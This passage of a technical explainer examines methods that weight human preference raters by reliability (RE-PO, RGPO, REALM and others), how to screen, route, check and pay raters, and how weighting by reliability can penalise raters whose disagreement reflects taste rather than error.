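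A rater's new η is the average weight of their labels. In practice, the program moves η a tenth of the way towards the batch's average after each batch. Every rater's η starts at 0.9. The extra work lengthened training by about 11% on average.

Some of the labels with the lowest weights look like mistakes. One prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 to classify a text about a film. The chosen response gave the right number, followed by a long series of made-up problems, some with wrong answers. The rejected response gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037.

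### When the rater is right and the model is wrong

Because RE-PO uses the model's own predictions to estimate which labels are correct, it can discount raters who correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives higher probabilities to confident answers than to accurate ones, and an expert keeps choosing accurate answers that the model gives a probability of 0.2. If the expert's η starts at 0.9, the expert's labels get a weight of 0.69, which becomes the new η. If the model's predictions stay the same, η falls to 0.36 in the next round, then to 0.12 and 0.03. Once η is below 0.5, training pushes the model away from the expert's choices. The η of a rater who makes the same mistake as the model approaches 1.

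Real training is less extreme. The expert also judges pairs on which the model is right, which raises the expert's η, and the model may learn from the corrections before the expert loses influence. The outcome depends partly on whether the model or the expert's η changes faster.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to trust wrong labels. They started from models that already followed instructions well and did not see this happen. Their proof that the updates find each rater's true η assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

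In a controlled test, they treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, added artificial errors and trained a half-billion-parameter model. The estimates of η closely followed the true values. But the artificial errors had no particular connection to the model's own biases, so the test does not cover a case like the expert's.

### RE-PO's results

Cao and colleagues trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on preference data built from UltraFeedback prompts. They added RE-PO to DPO and three related losses (IPO, SimPO and CPO). The table compares RE-PO with the standard losses and with label smoothing, which treats every label as correct with the same fixed probability. The figures are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, corrected for answer length.

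| Loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, smoothing | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama, standard | Llama, smoothing | Llama, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

Before preference training, Mistral scored 21.1% and Llama 29.7%. RE-PO did better than the standard loss in all eight comparisons, by 3.4 percentage points on average. Label smoothing, which is much simpler, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight.

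The largest gain, seven points for DPO on Mistral, depended on the settings. Cao and colleagues tried seven other combinations of starting η and update speed, which gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points. Two of them had lower win rates than plain DPO before the correction for length. The main results use the settings that did best in this test, so seven points is probably an overestimate.

None of these results shows that weighting raters helps. The UltraFeedback data does not identify raters, so the researchers treated all labels as coming from one person. With a single η for the whole dataset, RE-PO can distinguish labels only by how well they fit the model's predictions.

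They also tested RE-PO on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 identified raters compared about 10,500 pairs of answers. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. With a different language model as the judge, the gains were 2.7 and 4.1 points. Most raters ended with an η close to 1, but some ended much lower, whatever the starting value. Cao and colleagues regard these raters as noisy, although η would be low both for a careless rater and for one who consistently disagrees with the model.

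The study does not report a run on MultiPref with one η shared by all raters, so it does not show how much of the gain came from telling raters apart. With DPO on Llama, the gain was 4.4 points on MultiPref and 3.3 points on UltraFeedback, where there were no raters to tell apart.

### How RGPO uses agreement

RGPO (Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization), from Huang and colleagues, sets the weight without using the model's predictions. The method needs several votes on each pair, which few public datasets provide. The researchers used MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five raters for most of its roughly 12,000 pairs.

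MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally came with only the combined labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes and found that raters disagreed on the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Agreement was low, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

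RGPO first runs Dawid-Skene with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. It labels each pair with the most probable answer and discards the ties. A rater's reliability is their chance of being right, averaged over the three possible true answers.

The next step measures agreement among the raters who picked a side. Each gets a share of the vote proportional to their reliability. If P is the total share for one side, the entropy of the vote is

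H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The program multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

½ × (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1 for large inputs, and λ is 1 by default. For equally reliable raters, the weights are as follows.

| Vote | Agreement, 1 − H | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
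| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Even split | 0 | 0.50 |

Because of the scaling, the method reduces the weight of pairs with split votes much less than its description suggests. A pair with a 3–2 vote counts 58% as much as a unanimous pair, but would count only 3% as much without scaling. Changing λ changes the maximum weight, but the minimum is always 0.5.

The weight is also a poor measure of how good the raters are. The shares always add up to 1, so four poor raters who agree give a pair the same weight as four excellent ones. When raters disagree, shares proportional to reliability have the same weakness as any vote weighted in proportion to accuracy. In the earlier example, one rater with an accuracy of 0.9 picks A and two with 0.6 pick B. If ties are impossible, Dawid-Skene would put the probability that A is the right label at 0.8. But the rater who picked A has only 43% of the vote, so the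 pair gets a weight of 0.51, almost as if it were a toss-up.

### What produces RGPO's gains

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref with the whole method and with parts of it. Plain DPO used a vote that counted every rater equally. The last column gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
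| No preference training | 30.28% | 36.9% |
| DPO | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| DPO without votes that raters were unsure of | 36.08% | 45.2% |
| RGPO | 38.30% | 46.6% |
| RGPO, label inference only | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| RGPO, agreement weights only | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| RGPO with unscaled weights | 35.54% | not reported |

Label inference alone accounts for 1.9 of the 2.75 points gained on AlpacaEval 2. The agreement weights added little by themselves and lowered the Arena-Hard score. Unscaled weights, which nearly remove contested pairs from training, cancelled the benefit of the inferred labels. The weights therefore seem to help only when they are mild.

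The tests of λ also suggest that weighting contributes little. The highest AlpacaEval 2 score, 39.08%, came at λ = 3, where the weights ranged only from 0.50 to 0.66. Scores rose and fell irregularly between 36% and 39% as λ increased, which looks more like random variation than a trend. The study reports only one random seed for training, so it does not show how much results vary between runs.

Label inference improves some labels, but it also discards many more pairs than an equal vote does. An equal vote left 12% of MultiPref pairs tied, and Dawid-Skene raised this to 29%. The training set shrank by 19%, from 9,177 pairs to 7,424. (Huang and colleagues also report faster training, but the time per pass through the data fell by the same 19%.) Part of RGPO's gain could therefore come from removing contested pairs, which a team could do by looking at the votes, without estimating any rater's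 reliability.

The closest check was to remove the votes that raters had marked as unsure or random guesses. This raised the scores by less than RGPO did, but only 4% of votes were marked this way. A fairer control would remove as many pairs as RGPO does, either at random or based on how close the vote was.

In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) did run a random control of this kind, on a simpler task. They trained GPT-4o with DPO to decide whether social media posts were sexist, using the majority label of six raters as the chosen response. F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.819 with the half of the pairs that ranked highest for reliability (which mostly meant agreement between raters), 0.814 with a random half and 0.821 with all the pairs. These differences are too small to be meaningful. Training only on the posts with 3–3 votes gave 0.653, worse than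 the untrained model's 0.724, but leaving evenly split pairs out of a large mixed dataset hardly mattered. A yes/no task needs little data, so these results may not carry over to open-ended answers.

RGPO did not help everywhere. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MultiPref, adding RGPO lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO and from 81.3% to 80.9% with IPO. Training the same model on HelpSteer2 lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 49.1% to 44.3% with DPO and to 46.4% with RGPO, so RGPO only reduced the loss. The largest improvement in AlpacaEval 2 win rate corrected for length was 11.7 points, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2 with SimPO. Plain SimPO had cut the uncorrected win rate there from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back only to 25.6%.

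The HelpSteer2 results also cannot show how much it helps to know which rater cast each vote, because the dataset does not identify raters. Huang and colleagues instead treated the first vote on every pair as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on. They found that average scores and estimated reliability differed by vote position, and took this as evidence that position captures real differences in rating behaviour. But the number of votes varies between pairs, so later positions cover a different selection of pairs, and that alone could produce such differences. With DPO on Llama, RGPO gained 3.0 points on HelpSteer2 with these made-up identities and 2.75 on MultiPref with real ones.

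Language models judged all the win rates for RE-PO and RGPO. This is a particular problem for RE-PO, which favours the trained model's preferences over a rater's when they conflict. The judge may have similar preferences to the trained model, because language models learn from similar data. It could then score RE-PO higher for ignoring a rater who was right. Using a second language model as the judge does not rule this out, and neither study reports a comparison judged by people.

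### How REALM learns expertise

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply the idea to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to give an answer directly instead of learning from comparisons. Their method works for tasks with a fixed list of K possible answers, such as deciding whether a comment is a personal attack. Each rater has an expertise E between 0 and 1, and the probability that the rater gives answer y is

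E × P(y) + (1 − E)/K

where P(y) is the model's own probability for y. The rater behaves as if they answered according to the model's prediction with probability E and guessed otherwise. Training adjusts the model and every rater's E together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Suppose there are four possible answers and the model gives a rater's answer a probability of 0.2. For a rater with E = 0.9, the formula gives 0.18 + 0.025 = 0.205. The first term is 88% of the total, so the label has 88% of its usual effect on the model. For a rater with E = 0.1, the terms are 0.02 and 0.225, so the label has only 8% of its usual effect.

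With two possible answers, this is the same model of occasional guessing that Aczel and colleagues use, so in RE-PO's terms η cannot fall below 0.5. An expert who keeps contradicting the language model can therefore lose all influence, but training will not push the language model away from that expert's answers.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real labels from four datasets, using two sizes of Flan-T5, an older language model. The table gives accuracy for the smaller size.

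| Dataset | One label per item: ordinary training | One label per item: REALM | All labels: ordinary training | All labels: Dawid-Skene first | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.6% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

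Across both model sizes on the first three datasets, REALM beat the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average and 7.7 at most. The average gain was 4.2 points with one label per item and 1.6 with several. Majority vote and Dawid-Skene cannot help with one label per item, but REALM can still compare each rater's labels with the model's predictions. REALM made almost no difference on the fourth dataset, which came from trained raters of similar quality.

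The researchers made the differences between raters unusually large by keeping only those who agreed most and least with the correct answers. For personal attacks, they kept 150 from each group. A team with a more ordinary mix of raters should expect smaller gains.

They also simulated raters on multiple-choice questions, where REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 tests, by 5.0 points on average. Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. In one test, each question had two options, and the three raters were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time. Only 37% of the labels were correct, which is worse than guessing, so ordinary training taught the largest model to prefer wrong answers. It scored 26%, compared with 76% for REALM. The two bad raters were mostly reversing the answers, though the paper describes them as almost random.

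Estimates of rater reliability have to update quickly. In the same two-option task, a smaller model trained with REALM reached 66% accuracy when the expertise values could change fast, but only 41% when they changed slowly, because the model learned the wrong labels first. RE-PO also did worse with slow updates.

The model's own knowledge can protect against poor raters who outvote a good one. In one simulation, one reliable rater and two poor ones each labelled every question in a four-option science quiz. Training on Dawid-Skene's labels gave an accuracy of 19.4%, below chance, because the two poor raters dominated its estimates. REALM reached 56.6%, probably because the pretrained model agreed more often with the reliable rater from the start, which was enough to identify that rater. On a subject the model gets wrong, the same mechanism would work against a lone expert.

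A version of REALM with separate expertise values for each task also beat ordinary training. REALM cannot yet handle free-form answers, because its formula needs a fixed list of answers that a careless rater could guess from. Its expertise estimates were weakest when there were two options, as there are in every preference comparison. The largest model tested had only 780 million parameters.

### Resisting errors without knowing the raters

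Some losses reduce the effect of wrong labels without using the raters' identities. Label smoothing pulls every prediction towards the same target, so with a target of 0.9, the push on a pair is 0.9 − p. RE-PO uses w as the target. This equals η when the model gives both responses equal probability, which matches label smoothing with a target of η, but it is lower for labels to which the model gives low probability.

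rDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to undo the errors on average. If a fraction ρ of labels is wrong, its loss for a pair is

[(1 − ρ) × loss for the label − ρ × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ρ)

Averaged over correct and incorrect labels, this equals the loss for the correct label. However, it does not identify the wrong labels, and it strengthens the push from every label. At ρ = 0.2 and p = 0.2, the push is 1.13, compared with 0.80 in DPO, even if the label is wrong. Correct labels on the same or similar pairs have to cancel the errors. The team also has to know ρ in advance.

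Hölder-DPO (Fujisawa et al., 2025) does not need ρ. Its loss gives almost no influence to a label that contradicts the model strongly enough. RE-PO's push shrinks in the same way, from 0.49 at p = 0.2 to 0.07 at p = 0.01 for a rater with η = 0.9. Both methods therefore risk ignoring a correct but surprising label.

In Cao and colleagues' UltraFeedback tests on Mistral, rDPO reached 28.1% and Hölder-DPO 30.1%, compared with 28.5% for plain DPO. On Llama, they reached 37.3% and 39.3%, both below plain DPO's 40.8%. RE-PO beat them on both models, again without rater identities. These figures come from the team that developed RE-PO, and they cover only one kind of data.

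### What rater identity adds

A simple calculation shows when it helps to know who gave each label. In the model behind RE-PO, the information in a label is proportional to (2η − 1)² when the language model favors neither response. If raters are anonymous, training has to use the average η for every label. Suppose that average is 0.8, with half the labels coming from better raters and half from worse ones.

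| η of the two groups | Information per label, raters unknown | Information per label, raters known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 3% |
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 25% |
| 1 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 44% |

Knowing which rater gave each rating helps a great deal when raters differ in quality, but little when they are similar. This fits REALM's results, which were best with a mix of the most and least accurate raters. When the raters were of similar quality, REALM did no better than ordinary training.

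The calculation assumes the team knows each η. Raters in MultiPref gave an average of 184 votes each, but some gave very few. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores in that dataset mostly belonged to these raters, so a low score often meant too little data. A prior would help, as it does in other models of rater skill.

A low score can also reflect unusual taste. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by hand. More than 75% of the disagreements were influenced by unclear prompts or personal preferences, such as how long or detailed an answer should be. Errors in the answers contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. RE-PO and RGPO treat all these disagreements as evidence of how reliable raters are.

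Shuffling the rater codes in MultiPref and training again would directly test what rater identity adds. If the gains stayed the same, they would have to come from the model's predictions or from discarding contested pairs. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report this test.

Few other datasets would allow it. Wang and colleagues had to rule out many datasets because they contain only one combined label per item, and HelpSteer2 has individual votes but no rater codes. Publishers could fix this without revealing anything personal by giving each rater a random code, because RE-PO, RGPO and REALM need only a record of which labels came from the same person.

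## Choosing, testing and paying raters

Weighting raters by reliability reduces the harm from bad labels, but the team still pays for those labels. It can pay for fewer of them by choosing raters well, deciding which rater sees which pair, and paying in a way that rewards care.

### Screening before hiring

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI's researchers did the same flagging and ranking, and looked for applicants who agreed with them about 75% of the time. They also scored the written answers and looked for an average of 6 out of 7.

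The test did not visibly make raters more consistent with one another. The screened raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a separate group OpenAI used from the same suppliers who had not taken the test. The test may still have helped in other ways, for example by finding people who could write good answers.

How often an applicant matches the developer's staff also depends on taste as well as skill. Suppose half the pairs in a test have a factual answer and half are a matter of taste. Two applicants each match the staff on 90% of the factual pairs, but one matches them on 80% of the taste pairs and the other on only 55%. Their overall scores are 85% and 72.5%, so a 75% cutoff would reject the second applicant, who is equally good with facts. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three early RLHF projects,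 including InstructGPT, in which raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. A 75% cutoff allows 25% disagreement, which is within that range.

More recent disclosures can be much less detailed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, gives too little detail about the company's raters for outsiders to judge how well it selects them.

### Sending each pair to the right rater

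Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let each rater's β depend on the pair being compared. They simulated four raters, each with a different area of expertise. The raters compared short clips of a program learning two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk.

Sending each pair to the rater with the highest β raised the average final reward for walking from 259 to 890, out of a possible 1,000, and for balancing from 396 to 756. Each average comes from only five runs. The walking improvement is much more certain than the balancing one, which is less than two standard errors because the balancing runs varied so much.

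The program had every rater's β for every pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that a real team could not know these values, and suggest estimating expertise from how raters respond to similar questions. A simpler approximation is to match raters' qualifications to the topic of the prompt. Some pairs will still be hard to place. In the simulation, for example, a pair could combine clips from two raters' areas, so that neither rater judged it well.

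### When a less consistent rater is more informative

A less accurate rater is sometimes the better one to ask. Suppose a team already knows that output A is better than output B, but not whether the margin is 1 or 3. A perfect rater picks A in both cases, so the answer doesn't help determine the margin. A rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time at a margin of 1 and 95% at a margin of 3. If this rater picks B, the probability that the margin is 1 rises from 50% to 85%. With 20 independent answers, the team would be right about 93% of the time if it guessed a margin of 1 when three or more answers were B, and a margin of 3 otherwise.

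*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a rule for choosing raters. For each available rater, the program calculates how each possible answer would change its estimate and how large the error would then be. It averages these errors, weighted by the probability of each answer, and asks the rater with the lowest average. The table applies the rule to two cases and shows how much of the original uncertainty (measured as variance) would remain, on average, after one answer.

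| Rater | Margin is 3 or −3 | Margin is 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 100% | 100% |
| β = 0.5 | 60% | 95% |
| β = 1 | 18% | 91% |
| β = 2 | 1% | 94% |
| Perfect | 0% | 100% |

When the team doesn't know which output is better, it should ask the most consistent rater. Once it knows the order, a rater with β near 1 is more useful, though a single answer removes only about 9% of the uncertainty.

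Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. The program had to learn how much people value a restaurant's cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it caters for vegans. It could choose among 21 raters, whose β values were spaced evenly from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. It began with the most consistent raters and moved to less consistent ones as its estimates became more certain. This gave more accurate estimates than always asking the most consistent rater, choosing raters at random, or always asking the rater with β = 1.

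The method requires the team to know each rater's β. If a rater picks A 73% of the time, the margin could be 1 with β = 1, or 3 with β = 0.33. The team also needs many answers about the same quantity. It can put the question to several raters, or use different pairs that share features, as the restaurant simulation did. Asking one person the same question 20 times won't work, because they will remember their earlier answers.

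The raters must also make the kind of mistake the Boltzmann model describes, which becomes rarer as the margin grows. Random clicks are equally common at every margin, so they provide no information about its size.

Teams that only need to rank outputs can often ignore how much better one output is than another, but the difference matters when a choice has uncertain results. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends AI conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better choice, even though the student would still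 rank the three types of paper in the same order.

For human raters, asking how much better one output is, as many rating interfaces already do, would usually be easier than collecting mistakes.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

Barnett and colleagues' program only learns, and it looks just one question ahead. Freedman and colleagues later extended it to a program that must also act. At each step, the extended program either takes an action, which earns a reward it cannot see, or pays to ask a rater. It keeps a probability for every possible combination of rewards and outcomes, simulates many sequences of future steps, and picks the step that leads to the highest expected total reward.

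The experiment used 20 versions of the conference task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The program could ask three professors, whose β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. It earned more in total than programs that explored for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. It also did far better when it could choose the professor than when it was assigned one at random.

The simpler programs were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they always asked the professor with β = 0.01. Even when two types of paper differ by 7, this professor picks the better one only 51.7% of the time. Choosing a professor at random is also a weak alternative when two of the three are almost guessing. The test therefore shows that avoiding useless raters helps, but it gives little evidence about how useful moderately inconsistent raters are.

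Freedman and colleagues suggest that the professor with β = 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, because mistakes reveal the size of a difference. That is right in theory, but measuring the size this way can take many answers. In the conference example, the program needs to know whether application papers are worth 3 more than benchmark papers or only 1 more. The professor with β = 0.01 would prefer application papers 50.75% of the time in the first case and 50.25% in the second. It would take about 40,000 answers to make that difference as large as two standard errors.

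In a second experiment, the raters were three kinds of COVID-19 test: symptom surveys, antigen tests and PCR tests, with β and price rising in that order. The program had to find the better of two vaccines while keeping infections and testing costs low. It found the better vaccine with few tests. A program that gave out treatments at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more because it saved the cost of testing, but it never learned which vaccine was better.

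Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β by asking every rater about the same pair many times. The log-odds of picking the better output equal β times the margin, so a rater who is right 95% of the time has about three times the β of one who is right 73% of the time, whatever the margin is. They tried this on two simulated raters, with β values of 0.01 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, so the estimates were typically off by about 0.25. Estimates with that much error can separate a skilled rater from a guesser, but they are not precise enough for choosing between two fairly good raters.

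### Checking raters when no answer is correct

When a comparison has no correct answer, a company can check a rater by having an expert judge some of the same pairs, or by showing the rater some pairs twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare these two checks in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). They assume that a rater judges a share q of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest.

The expert check works badly on close calls, because careful people also disagree about them. Suppose people split 70:30 on every pair, and the expert chooses with the same probabilities. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a guesser 50%. If raters instead see the same pair twice, the researchers expect a careful one to repeat their first choice nearly every time. The table is based on an assumed rate of 95%.

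| Check | Agreement, q = 1 | Agreement, q = 0.8 | Pairs needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges the same pair | 58% | 56.4% | about 3,800 |
| Rater judges the pair twice | 95% | 86% | about 60 |

The last column gives the number of pairs at which the difference equals two standard errors. Real datasets also contain easier pairs, and Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that even an ideal expert check would need between 100 and 500 pairs per rater on three well-known datasets. If each rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to check a few hundred of them, and the company might as well pay the expert to do the labelling.

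The advantage of repeated pairs depends on why raters split 70:30. If 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, a careful rater will repeat their choice. But if each person picks A 70% of the time, a careful rater will repeat their choice on only 58% of pairs, and the second check will be no better than the first. Real raters are probably somewhere in between, like those in PRISM, whose scores were not always consistent.

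Consistency is also easy to fake. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeated pair without reading anything. Swapping the two sides on the second showing catches raters who always click on the left, but not those who always pick the longer answer.

### Setting the bonus

The same study works out how to pay raters based on these checks. In the simplest contract, the company pays a base salary and adds a bonus if the rater gives the same answer on at least k of the n repeated pairs. Extra care improves the chance of a bonus mainly for a rater whose score is close to the threshold, so a threshold that is too easy or too hard gives the rater little reason to work harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that under a well-designed bonus the rater aims slightly above the threshold, by a distance proportional to √(log n / n). The company should therefore set the threshold that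 far below the score it wants.

The alternative is linear pay, which rises steadily with the share of repeated pairs that match. Suppose one extra percentage point of care takes effort worth $1 to the rater. In the example above, that extra care raises the expected share of matches by 0.45 percentage points, so the company must pay about $2.22 for each percentage point of matches to make it worthwhile. If raters care only about their average pay, this contract works as well as observing their effort directly.

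Most people dislike uncertain pay, however, and the company has to compensate them for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove how fast the resulting loss shrinks as the number of repeated pairs, n, grows:

- With a bonus, the loss is proportional to 1/√(n log n).
- With linear pay, it is proportional to 1/n, and no other contract can shrink it at a faster rate.

Going from 25 to 100 repeated pairs would cut the loss to about 42% of its original size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. These rates hold when there are many repeated pairs, so linear pay may not be better for a small check. The result also assumes the rater can choose any level of care. With only a few possible levels, such as careful and careless, a bonus would work much better, and the loss would shrink exponentially.

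The mathematics also assumes that the company knows how much the rater dislikes effort and risk, and how often a careful rater repeats a choice. The paper tests its contracts with calculations and simulated raters, so it doesn't show whether real raters would respond by reading more carefully or by finding an easier way to be consistent.

### Comparisons by ordinary users

Some chatbot companies occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users understand their own questions well, but nobody pays them to choose carefully. The companies also cannot insert gold questions or repeated pairs, because the users write the prompts.

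Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer. A user who chooses carefully on a share q of occasions, and at random otherwise, will pick the stronger model with probability

½ + q(μ − ½)

If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 90% of the time, a user with q = 0.5 picks it 70% of the time, and a user who guesses picks it 50% of the time. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, and then how attentive each user probably is. It needs only a record of which model each user picked, not the text of the answers.

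The company has to know μ, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be always attentive with μ = 0.6, or attentive only a fifth of the time with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having staff or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. With 30 comparisons, an estimate of 0.74 would have a standard error of 0.08. Cai and Li also assume that μ is the same for everyone, although users who ask mostly easy questions may see little difference between the models.

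The method was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and a language model was then trained with DPO. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the same model before training. The last column shows what the result would be if the company knew every user's true attentiveness.

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Users who seemed attentive | Users who were attentive |
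|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When both answers came from the same model, the method could not distinguish attentive users from guessers. With two different models, it achieved roughly half to two-thirds of the possible gain. The best share of users to keep depended on how many were careless, and was 80% when most were attentive.

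The simulation used one reward model to generate every attentive user's choices, so they all had the same taste. Real users may prefer the weaker model for a good reason, such as shorter answers. The method would treat them as careless and drop them. The remaining data would then favour the stronger model's style more than real users do.

### When agreement is the wrong thing to pay for

A company could also pay raters for agreeing with one another, but this can reward guessing what the majority will say. Suppose raters label answers as acceptable or harmful, each honest rater calls 90% of them acceptable, and any two honest raters agree on 88%. Someone who labels everything acceptable without reading it agrees with an honest rater 90% of the time, and earns more. An honest rater who notices a rare problem also loses money by reporting it if most others have missed it.

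Peer-prediction mechanisms, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, pay raters according to how well their labels predict those of other raters. A version that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013 deals with the lazy rater by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It estimates chance agreement by comparing one rater's label for one answer with another rater's label for a different answer. Two honest raters would match 82% of the time by chance, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They match 88% of the time on the same answer, so an honest rater earns 88 − 82 = 6 points. The lazy rater matches an honest one 90% of the time whether or not they are labelling the same answer, and so earns nothing.

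If the other raters work carefully and honestly, each rater then does best by doing the same, and no other shared strategy pays more. This result assumes that raters do better than chance and make errors independently, that the items look alike in advance, and that each rater uses the same strategy on all of them. Each item also needs at least two raters, which most preference datasets don't have.

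The assumption that raters' errors are independent easily fails in preference comparisons. Suppose honest raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time and agree on 66% of pairs. If the answers' sides are shuffled, raters pick left and right equally often, so agreement by chance is 50%.

| Strategy, if the other rater is honest | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement by chance | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
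| Judge honestly | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Always pick the longer answer | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

Picking the longer answer earns more here, and if both raters do it, they agree every time and each earns 50 points. The correction works against raters who ignore the item completely, but not against those who share a shortcut that depends on the item. A company that knows about a shortcut can add gold questions that the shortcut gets wrong, such as pairs in which the longer answer is plainly worse.

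## When disagreement is not error

Paying raters for agreement can penalise an honest rater for reporting a problem the others missed, and weighting raters by reliability can penalise one for unusual taste. Dawid-Skene assumes that every pair has one right answer, and the Boltzmann model assumes that every output has one true score, so raters who consistently want something different from the majority look like bad raters.

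### Seven raters like it brief, three like it detailed

Suppose ten raters compare many pairs of accurate answers. Each pair has one brief answer and one detailed answer, shown in random order. Seven raters prefer brief answers and three prefer detailed ones. Each rater follows their own preference on 90% of the pairs, so brief answers get 66% of all votes.

If Dawid-Skene starts from the vote shares, its first round estimates the accuracy of the seven majority raters at about 65% and of the three minority raters at 39%. Later rounds move these estimates to about 90% and 10%, because the model converges on the brief answer as correct in nearly every pair. The log-odds weights are then 2.2 and −2.2, so a minority rater's vote for the detailed answer counts as evidence for the brief one.

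The model therefore gives the brief answer higher odds of being right after a split vote than after a unanimous one, which is absurd. When the seven pick the brief answer and the three pick the detailed one, the odds that the brief answer is right are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. When all ten pick the brief answer, three of the votes count against it, and the odds fall to 9⁴, or about 6,600 to one.

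The Boltzmann model treats the three no better. If the seven have β = 1, their choices imply a margin of 2.2 in favour of brief answers. The other three pick the brief answer 10% of the time, which gives them a β of −1, the same as someone who reverses the right answers on purpose. Plain Bradley-Terry, fitted to the pooled votes, gives a margin of 0.66. Accounting for rater skill more than triples the margin, and a reward model trained to match it would predict that people choose the brief answer 90% of the time instead of 66%.

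Weighting by reliability can also discard useful votes on pairs where all the raters want the same thing. Suppose half the pairs differ in factual accuracy, and each of the ten raters is right on 90% of those. The three now have an overall accuracy of 50%, so their weight is zero and their votes don't count even on the factual pairs, which they judge as well as anyone.

### The case for one right answer

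Defenders of reliability models can reply that many questions have better and worse answers. "Jacob Zuma" is wrong however many raters prefer it. Some raters are also spammers, and a team that treats every dissenter as holding a legitimate minority view will train on the spammers' clicks. A developer who wants a single model has to settle on one behaviour, and can use the inferred label as a summary of the votes without regarding it as the truth.

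The argument about summaries fails in the example because a fair summary would show less certainty for a 7–3 vote than for a 10–0 vote. When two answers differ only in style, the plain vote share describes the raters better.

The other arguments are strongest for questions that someone can check, though even experts can disagree about those. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web links they judged.

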